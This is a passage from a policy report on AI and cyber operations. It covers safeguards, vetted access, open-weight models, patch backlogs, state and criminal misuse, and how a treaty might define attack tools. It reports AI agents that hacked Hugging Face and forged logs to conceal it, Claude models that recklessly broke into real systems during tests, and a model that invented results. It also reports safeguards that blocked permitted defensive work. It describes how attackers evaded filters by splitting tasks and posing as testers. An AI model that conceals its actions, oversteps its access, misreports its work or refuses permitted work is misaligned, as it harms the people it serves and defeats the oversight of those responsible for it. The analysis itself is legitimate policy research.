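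Anthropic chose strict safeguards for its public models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), they "block most cyber work". The company tested the safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 cyber tasks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that those on Opus 5.5 stopped an ordinary user on the first prompt of every task.

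Safeguards against cyberattacks can also block defensive work. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a software engineer who asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. It found one that he could fix with a single line, but then the safeguards stopped the work and referred him to a programme for exceptions. He finished the analysis with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is one person's experience, and he did not say which Claude model he used, but his account drew more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News.

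Anthropic's usage policy allowed what he was doing. Since 12 November 2026, it has stated that it does not prohibit security research on systems "you own or operate". The policy depends on ownership, which a filter cannot detect. Anthropic says it is working to reduce such false alarms. It also says that ordinary secure development, such as reviewing code and patching known problems, needs no special permission.

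The filters on hosted models seem to stop casual misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways of getting around safeguards. These worked against GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test, and never against the safeguarded Claude models. However, the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and tests of simple techniques are weak evidence of what a patient, well-funded attacker could do. Attackers can also split an operation into pieces that each look like normal programming.

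Anthropic's confidence in its filters is recent. In May, Anthropic stated in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. Less than three weeks later, it announced the public release of Fable 5.

### Vetted access

When a developer cannot tell a user's purpose from a request, it can check the user instead. Under vetted access, the developer gives a model, or its cyber functions, only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

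Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 together with Mythos Preview. The launch partners were large technology companies, and Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software access to the model. The company wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected models with similar abilities to spread soon. By June the project had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

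The Cyber Verification Program opened a similar route to a wider group. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers it has had since October. The table's last column shows how many of the 50 CyScenarioBench tasks Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked.

| Access | Main uses | Who can apply | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetting | Reviewing code, patching known problems, sorting security alerts | Anyone | 50 |
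| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | 46 |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | 0 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | no figure |

Applicants must prove their identity with a photo ID, and organisations must also provide their registration details. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. It generally records what vetted users do, and forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier.

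Under these rules, access depends on who sent a request rather than on what it says. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on application security, describes a researcher whom the safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved in the afternoon. It calls the system "capability-blind at first contact" and "identity-aware after verification".

The benchmark results show that filters can distinguish broad types of work but cannot distinguish an authorised attack from an unauthorised one. Defense Access permits malware analysis but still blocked 46 of the 50 tasks. With Red Team Access, Opus 5.5 completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards, so vetting and monitoring are the only protections left at that level.

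OpenAI has taken the same approach. On 30 April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders under its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that, as a side effect, the two companies now help decide which security firms can use the best tools.

Vetting has practical weaknesses. A criminal could steal an approved user's account, which is presumably why Anthropic requires strong login protection and short-lived access keys. Honest defenders may also have to wait for approval. The company aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, but says high demand is delaying the Red Team reviews. Independent researchers cannot apply for Red Team Access.

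Some products avoid the problem by giving the customer the result without the model. Anthropic lets approved security firms sell services in which their own staff run Claude and customers receive only a finished report or repair, without writing prompts or seeing the raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced in August that the company had added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its tool for scanning and repairing an organisation's own code. Giving customers only the result comes closer than any filter to separating defence from attack, because a customer who receives a patch for her own program learns little that she can use against anyone else.

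But vetting does not guarantee that approved users will only defend. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* relays a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to adapt Mythos. Unnamed sources said the agency could use the model for operations against networks in China and Iran. If so, vetting limits who can attack with the model but does not restrict it to defense. That may satisfy the government that helps approve users, but it does not protect the governments whose networks are targeted.

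### Withholding what the models find

A developer can also withhold particular discoveries. Security researchers have long done this for short periods. By convention, they publish a flaw 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first, so that users have time to update.

Anthropic found so many flaws at once that it needed a way to prove its claims without revealing the flaws. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short string of characters that a formula produces from the text of the report. Nobody can work out the report from the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can run the formula on it and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was published. The public list of hashes had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026.

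Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until someone else finds it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 findings that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November, more than 1,600 entries on the list of findings were marked as duplicates, up from two in September. Some of these may be repeats within Anthropic's own results, but attackers with similar tools could also have found any that outsiders found first.

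Cryptography is a harder case. A maintainer can patch a faulty program in days, but a weak encryption method has to be replaced in thousands of products. According to Digg's summary of a *New York Times* report, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic in early December 2026 to pause their cryptography research, after the companies told the government that their models had found weaknesses. The agency also asked them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it.

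In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. US officials urged organisations to move to newer encryption methods faster, which defenders can do without learning what the weaknesses are.

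The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supported careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The duplicates on Anthropic's list support her argument. The NSA has mixed interests because it protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and an unpublished weakness can help with either. The episode shows that two competing companies can restrict the same kind of finding at the same time, though both are American and were already talking to the same government.

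### What open-weight models change

Filters and vetting work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Neither applies to people who download an open-weight model, and they can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains. A skill removed during training would stay missing after the download, at least until somebody trained it back in, but every developer of open-weight models would have to remove it. Withholding a finding fails if someone else's model can make the same discovery.

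For most of 2026 this was a worry about the future, because open-weight models were poor at exploitation. That changed in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero.

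An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Vonk estimates that removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200.

Another tester, the security company Irregular, found that GLM-5.3 had some success at multi-stage attacks but sometimes broke its instructions, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

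An open-weight model of similar skill therefore followed Mythos Preview by roughly four to five months. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by more than those scores suggest, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since produced stronger models. Defenders can use such a lag to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool without restrictions. Glasswing was meant to create this head start, which has now run out for the abilities that Mythos Preview had in April.

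Developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means sending a rival's model many questions and training their own model on the answers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic traced about 16 million exchanges, made through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, was not among them, so these exchanges do not explain that model's abilities.

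Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and commentator, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models. The absence of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims rarely learn which model an intruder used. If the intruder ran a downloaded model, its developer has no records of that use that could help them find out.

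Defenders also benefit from open weights, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. The engineer whom Claude's safeguards blocked finished securing his project with GLM-5.3. The same model that helps attackers get around access controls also helps defenders whom those controls wrongly block, so a government that restricted it would hinder both groups.

### The backlog of unpatched flaws

If defence and attack cannot be fully separated, it matters which one gains more. Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers. When fuzzers first became widely used, people worried that they would help attackers find more flaws. They did, but fuzzing is now a standard part of defence. Similarly, developers could use models to remove flaws before releasing a program, leaving fewer for an attacker's model to find. Carlini and colleagues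 also warn that attackers could have the advantage in the meantime if companies release models carelessly.

The argument depends on defenders repairing what they find. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. The table shows Anthropic's own counts from its scans of open-source software since then.

| Date (2026) | Potential vulnerabilities found | Patched | Share patched |
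|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | 1.6% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | 1.7% |

The share has barely moved since September because the models keep finding flaws faster than people can review and patch them. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the findings by November and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, some without this review. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, compared with 6% in May according to figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. They are patching a larger share of the flaws they know about, but most findings have not reached them.

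Many maintainers are volunteers, and several told Anthropic in May that they could not keep up. Some asked it to report more slowly. Even after maintainers release a patch, organisations typically take weeks to install it.

Critics doubt that the backlog is as dangerous as it looks. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, noted in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and said there was "something fishy about the data". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic's public list marked only 217 flaws as fixed, about a third of the number on its dashboard. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also identified 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic's work had uncovered, two of which attackers had used.

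Severity is also disputed. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings assessed by both Claude and the maintainers as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. That is much less agreement than Anthropic reported between the model and the company's contractors. By November, the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer library, had looked at 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. A large part of the backlog may therefore be of little use to attackers, though maintainers still have to read the reports to find out.

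Companies that own their code have patched vulnerabilities much faster than projects that rely on volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In the first three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News, but that figure counts discoveries, which make software safer only once the vulnerabilities are fixed.

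When Anthropic announced a new programme for defenders in October, it wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). It has set up a $35 million fund for open-source security and is moving its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Models can also write patches, but people need to review them because the patches can introduce new flaws.

So far, the defensive gains have gone mainly to well-staffed organisations that control their own software. Users of volunteer-run projects or rarely updated equipment have gained less and may be worse off as exploitation becomes easier. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

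The backlog of unrepaired flaws also weakens the common objection that any limit on models' use for attack would cripple defence. Where repair is the bottleneck, as it is in open-source software, a limit on writing exploits would hinder defenders fairly little, because a maintainer can usually fix a flaw without one. A limit on finding flaws would hurt companies like Mozilla much more. Either limit would be hard to enforce on a model that anyone can download.

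## How states and criminals use AI models in cyber operations

The effect that limiting these models could still have depends partly on who already uses them for attacks. According to Premise 3, many states, companies and criminals can use them this way and do. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that sell the models, which publish reports on users they have banned. The reported cases range from a translated email to a break-in that ran for hours without supervision, so they need to be sorted by how much of the work the model did.

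### Four levels of use

- Text and research: the model writes messages, makes images, looks up information about a target or answers technical questions.
- Writing tools: the model writes programs that the intruder then runs, such as malware (software made to spy or do damage) or an exploit for a known flaw.
- Finding vulnerabilities: the model discovers zero-days, or helps someone to discover them.
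- Running the operation: an agent carries out much of the intrusion itself, while people choose the targets and review the results, or do even less.

The levels measure how much of the work the model does, which is a poor guide to how much harm an operation causes. An agent can run a whole operation with stolen passwords, without finding a new vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

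In 2025 most reported use was at the lower levels. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and had gained no new offensive abilities from its models. Some of the accounts OpenAI banned were linked to known Chinese groups, which used ChatGPT to help with scripts and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or running malware). Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The February issue of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series by Google's threat intelligence group, still described the benefits to attackers mainly as productivity gains.

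Attackers whom Anthropic catches seem to use AI most often to write malware and other offensive tools. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that 67.3% of them used AI for this purpose. The figure describes banned accounts at one company, so it may not hold for attackers in general.

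### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

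The operators had built software that ran many copies of Claude in parallel and gave each one a small task, such as mapping a network or testing a password. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Filters are unreliable because attackers can pass as hired testers in this way. The deception worked until the persistence of the activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations.

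Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and decided whether to exploit the weaknesses Claude had found, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw in a target's systems, exploit it and explore what lay behind it, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents by their value to an intelligence service, and the operator spent at most 20 minutes. At the busiest times, Claude received several requests per second, too many for a person to be typing them.

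Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic saw as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This was the first well-documented case of a model running much of an operation. It is weaker evidence that attackers were using models to find zero-days, because the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source testing tools and Anthropic described little advanced exploit development. The 80 to 90% figure is only Anthropic's estimate of effort, inferred from the speed and pattern of requests, and people still made the most important decisions. Anthropic did not explain in the report how it had linked the group to the Chinese state.

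CyberScoop reported that, as of February 2026, Google knew of no state group that had used its Gemini models to automate large parts of an attack. John Hultquist, an analyst at Google, suggested that spies might not want the extra speed of automation if it made them easier to detect. He expected AI to help small criminal groups more than states.

### The zero-day of May 2026

Three months later, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to the May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent criminals had joined forces to break into many victims at once. Their script used a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source program for administering computers through a web browser. The flaw let them skip two-factor authentication, but they still needed a valid username and password for each victim.

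Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw. The script looked like a textbook example, with neat formatting, long explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had made up. Google did not believe the model was Gemini.

These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. The type of flaw does fit Google's account. A programmer had written an exception into the program that contradicted its two-factor check. Like Copy Fail, such a mistake causes no crash, but a model reading the code can notice that the exception defeats the check's purpose. If a model did find the flaw, the case adds to the limited evidence that models can find flaws other than memory errors.

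Reports differ on whether the criminals used the exploit successfully. Google reported the flaw to the program's maker, which released a patch. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them. The Next Web wrote that they used the exploit before any defender knew of the flaw, which goes further than Google's account. The case is therefore better evidence that criminals can now prepare such attacks than that they have done damage with them.

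### Use by states in 2026

In the most detailed state case of 2026, Anthropic found an operator whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, military bodies and drone manufacturers. The stolen material included email records from at least eight organisations, the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

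The same operator broke into at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had described this method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch.

Claude helped at every stage of the Russian campaign, though a person still made each decision about whom to target. Anthropic was most concerned about how the operator kept malware from being detected. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the malware and, when they did, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders used to set spies back by learning to recognise their tools, because the spies then had to write new ones, but automation removes much of that work.

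Anthropic's other large espionage case involved Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations and set up agents that searched for vulnerabilities around the clock. One search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. The operators also used their own laboratory to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The case is stronger evidence of AI-assisted discovery than the script Google found, because Anthropic could observe the search itself. It is less clear whether the group worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic calls the activity espionage but names no sponsor, and one of the students was interviewing for an offensive role at a Chinese security company.

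Google has reported on other Chinese groups, including one that used publicly available agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* describes another, UNC6508, which targets American medical, academic and military research institutions. Google observed it running an open-weight model inside its victims' cloud accounts, which left the victims paying for the computing.

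The documented North Korean and Iranian uses are at lower levels. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them, a volume of work that Google considered impractical without AI. The work counts as writing tools because other people had already found the flaws. Attackers traced to Iran used Gemini to create realistic fake photographs to deceive their targets, and left details such as lighting and camera angles to the model.

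Russian groups also use models for simpler tasks. Google found that two kinds of malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code, apparently to disguise the rest. One program had 32 passages that checked whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

Public evidence about the United States and its allies is much thinner. The report that the NSA might use Mythos offensively is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources. The companies' threat reports would be unlikely to reveal such work, because they describe accounts banned for breaking the rules, and an agency with approved access does not break them. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are also all American. Their reports are good evidence that America's rivals use AI in cyber operations, but not that America and its allies use it less.

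### Extortion groups and lone attackers

Criminals and activists have used AI agents to run operations on a scale that until recently would have needed a team. The table shows three cases from Anthropic's September report.

| Attacker | Targets | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Data on about 200 customers of one provider; more than a terabyte from another company, including millions of payment card records |
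| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies in four days | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, for which the attacker wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets | Access to at least 14 of them; about 140,000 records with people's political opinions from one platform |

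All three used agents that could run for hours or days with little supervision. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they copied login credentials for more than 40 organisations in 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. People still decided whom to attack and how to make money from the results.

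The activist also used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, to take over at least four sites. Claude helped write and debug the exploit. Anthropic did not say whether the model or the activist found the flaw.

Many of these attackers stole API keys, the codes that let a company's programs use a model at the company's expense, instead of paying for access themselves. The activist ran an entire month-long campaign on stolen keys. Criminals now trade in such keys, and some set up fake discount services to collect more of them. Stolen keys are also a serious problem for vetted access, because the attacker's activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner.

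Some attackers have begun to target the AI tools that defenders use. SecurityBrief US reports that UNC6780, a criminal group that hides malware in shared software components, added text to its code to make AI-based security scanners fail or skip the harmful part.

In November 2026, Google reported what it believed was the first attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system used, which Google named exploit_agent. It watches widely used software for patches, works out which flaw each patch repairs, writes an exploit and runs it against targets. Stolen data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or state, but described the attackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in their code.

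People evidently built and configured exploit_agent, so "no human involved" applies only to the intrusions. The system also left conspicuous traces, which fits Hultquist's view that automation suits criminals better than spies. Copying the approach does not take much skill. Google saw attackers use free, publicly available agent software of this kind against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia.

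The attackers in Anthropic's September report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than the company's strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and the extortionist who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model failed each time. Safeguards and restricted access may explain this. The attackers may also have had no need for stronger models, since cheaper ones were good enough. The cases end in August, before attackers had much time to use GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released that month.

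### What the companies can see

Each company sees only part of how attackers use AI. Anthropic acknowledged that in the 2025 campaign it could see only what the attackers did with Claude. Google sees misuse of Gemini and learns about misuse of other models through Mandiant, its unit that investigates break-ins. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, so each company may see only a harmless-looking fragment. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers only Chinese propaganda on social media, which involves no break-ins.

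None of these companies can see attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. The most careful states probably work this way, because the alternative would leave a record of their targets on a foreign company's servers. The public cases therefore overrepresent attackers who were careless or who judged that an American model was worth the risk.

Other biases make the threat look larger. Anthropic said it had selected its most notable cases, which were not typical misuse. The companies also sell defensive products, and Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the exploit_agent findings alongside an advertisement for the company's AI security service. These biases don't make the cases false, but nobody can use the cases to estimate what share of attacks involve AI. Identifying the attackers is also often a judgement based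 on language, targets and habits, which can make an agreement harder to enforce.

### Whether attackers' methods have changed

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (January 2026) is more sceptical. It summarises a meeting of about 50 experts from government, industry and universities, who broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and states still relied mainly on phishing, stolen passwords and known vulnerabilities, because these methods worked and made money. One participant said that rational attackers would not build new tools while their existing ones still worked.

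The meeting took place in July 2025, before Anthropic discovered the Chinese campaign, but later evidence supports much of what the experts said about methods. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the attacks in its report were already familiar to defenders and involved phishing, stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and exposed services. Even exploit_agent attacks flaws that already have a patch.

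The experts' description of AI's role as incremental has held up less well. Agents now do work that used to require skilled staff, and they do it against many victims at once. Anthropic argues that this makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that were previously too small or too much trouble, because the cost of attacking each victim falls while the possible gains stay about the same. This can make a large difference even if attackers use existing methods.

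Attackers also appear to be using more zero-days. According to Otto, Google counted 22 exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The experts had expected defenders to use AI to find and patch flaws so quickly that attackers would turn to deceiving people instead. The count does not prove that AI found the additional flaws, and a single month may be unusual. Much of what attackers produce with AI is useless. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two vulnerabilities on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of which did not work and were probably AI-generated.

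Premise 3 is therefore right that attackers' use of AI has spread. Public reports document it among groups linked to four states, organised criminals and individuals, and in several of these cases agents ran much of the operation. The evidence that the strongest abilities have spread is weaker. Only a few attackers are known to have found or exploited new vulnerabilities with AI, and none of the attacks Anthropic has documented used a Mythos-class model. It is too late for an agreement to keep ordinary coding agents away from attackers, but one that covered only the most capable models could still limit attackers' access to the strongest abilities for as long as open-weight models remain less capable.

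### Operations nobody ordered

AI agents, rather than human attackers, carried out some of the break-ins of 2026. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and forged logs to hide what they had done. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report from September, describes these agents as rogue and mentions a second group of OpenAI agents that took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board for other AI agents. According to Otto, the attack on Hugging Face did not appear to be aimed at specific targets.

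Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they did not try to conceal anything. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents during tests of their models, according to CNN and *The Indian Express*.

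All of these were cyber operations, and the agents carried out the intrusions themselves. But no person chose the victims or wanted the result, so these incidents are not examples of states or criminals using AI. They widen premise 3 in a different way, because a company can now cause a cyber operation by running a capable agent without adequate controls.

Break-ins by runaway AI agents are hard to address in an agreement about what states may do. A promise not to order attacks would not cover them, but a rule on how developers test and contain their agents might. Victims would also struggle to tell an accident from an attack, and a government could falsely blame a runaway agent for a deliberate operation. However, no government benefits from break-ins that it did not order and cannot direct, so rivals share an interest in preventing them that they lack in espionage. By September, the United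 States wanted to talk with China about monitoring AI-directed attacks.

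## What a ban would have to name: exploits, tools, models or uses

To agree on limiting AI-enabled attacks, rival governments would first have to define what the limit covers. Premise 4 is that no workable definition exists. A workable definition would cover most of the operations governments want to stop without covering ordinary programming and security work. A ban could apply to the exploit, the tool that makes or delivers it, the AI model that can write both, or the hostile use.

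### Exploits

Exploits are easy to define as code or inputs that use a vulnerability. But a ban on them would cover the input that crashes an OpenBSD machine, which the maintainer needs to confirm the flaw and test her repair. Drafters could ban only exploits that give an attacker control of a machine, because maintainers can usually repair a flaw after seeing only the crash. However, hired testers would still lose a tool they need, and the narrower ban would let anyone use the OpenBSD input, even to keep a server offline.

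Even a perfectly enforced ban on exploits would not prevent most break-ins. More than two-thirds of the breaches in Verizon's latest study began without an exploited vulnerability. Intruders can use a stolen password or access token instead.

Inspectors also could not eliminate a stock of exploits as they do missiles, because people can regenerate a virtual item after deleting it. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a study of what cyber policy can learn from agreements on conventional weapons, lists this among the standard objections to cyber arms control. AI has made regeneration easier. A government that deleted its N-day exploits could soon recreate them with a system like exploit_agent, which works from published patches, but zero-day exploits would be harder to replace.

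### Cyber weapons as combinations of parts

Many proposals refer to "cyber weapons" instead of exploits. In 2015, Rosenzweig complained that nobody could define the term, although he had just tried to do so in a paper with Trey Herr, a colleague at George Washington University. Their PrEP model divides malicious software into a propagation method that carries it to the target, exploits that let it run there, and a payload that does what the attacker wants. In Herr's account, the combination is a weapon only if the payload can destroy or damage equipment or data.

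The model fits Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Stuxnet spread through USB drives and local networks, and used flaws in Windows to run on each new computer. Its payload searched for Siemens software that controls industrial machines, then made the machines damage themselves while operators saw normal readings. *Arms Control 2.0* (Mulbry, 2021) cites an estimate that Stuxnet damaged 984 centrifuges at one site.

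The model helps distinguish sabotage from spying. A spy's program may use the same propagation method and exploits as Stuxnet but carry a payload that only copies files. Lawyers can also apply different rules to each part. Herr and Rosenzweig asked which parts would fall under the American export rules for dual-use goods and which under the stricter rules for military ones.

But the definition depends heavily on the payload, and a destructive payload can be an ordinary program. A company about to sell its old computers might use a program that erases every disk on a network. The same program becomes a weapon through its use, when somebody runs it on another company's network. The definition also leaves out Volt Typhoon, which relied mostly on the administrators' own tools and installed nothing destructive.

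Agents make it harder to name what a ban would cover. Herr and Rosenzweig's model suits a weapon that exists as a package before anyone uses it, as Stuxnet did. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, by contrast, the operators gave copies of Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate. An agent can write the pieces of an attack as it needs them, so an inspector who searched its operator's computers the day before the attack might find only a general-purpose model and standard testing tools.

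Governments also disagree about what to define. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China and Russia, has an information security agreement that covers far more than software. Mulbry quotes its definition of "information war", which includes "mass psychologic[al] brainwashing to destabilize society and state". Critics read this as a justification for censorship. Even a perfect technical definition of malicious software would not settle this disagreement, because some governments also want to restrict what people say.

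### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Governments have already written and tried to apply one detailed definition of attack tools. Thirty-three countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement after the Cold War to coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members agree on a list, and each requires its own companies to get a licence before exporting listed items. In December 2013 they added "intrusion software". According to Mulbry, they were responding to sales of such software to governments that abused human rights, such as Libya's.

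The text defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that it would carry out instructions from outside. Notes to the definition excluded debuggers, tools for analysing compiled programs, and software for tracking lost devices.

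Members restricted exports of systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and of the "technology", meaning the know-how, for developing it. They did not restrict exports of intrusion software itself, which would have made an exporter of anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop. A company that sold police forces a system for infecting phones would need a licence to export the control console, but not the program on the suspect's phone.

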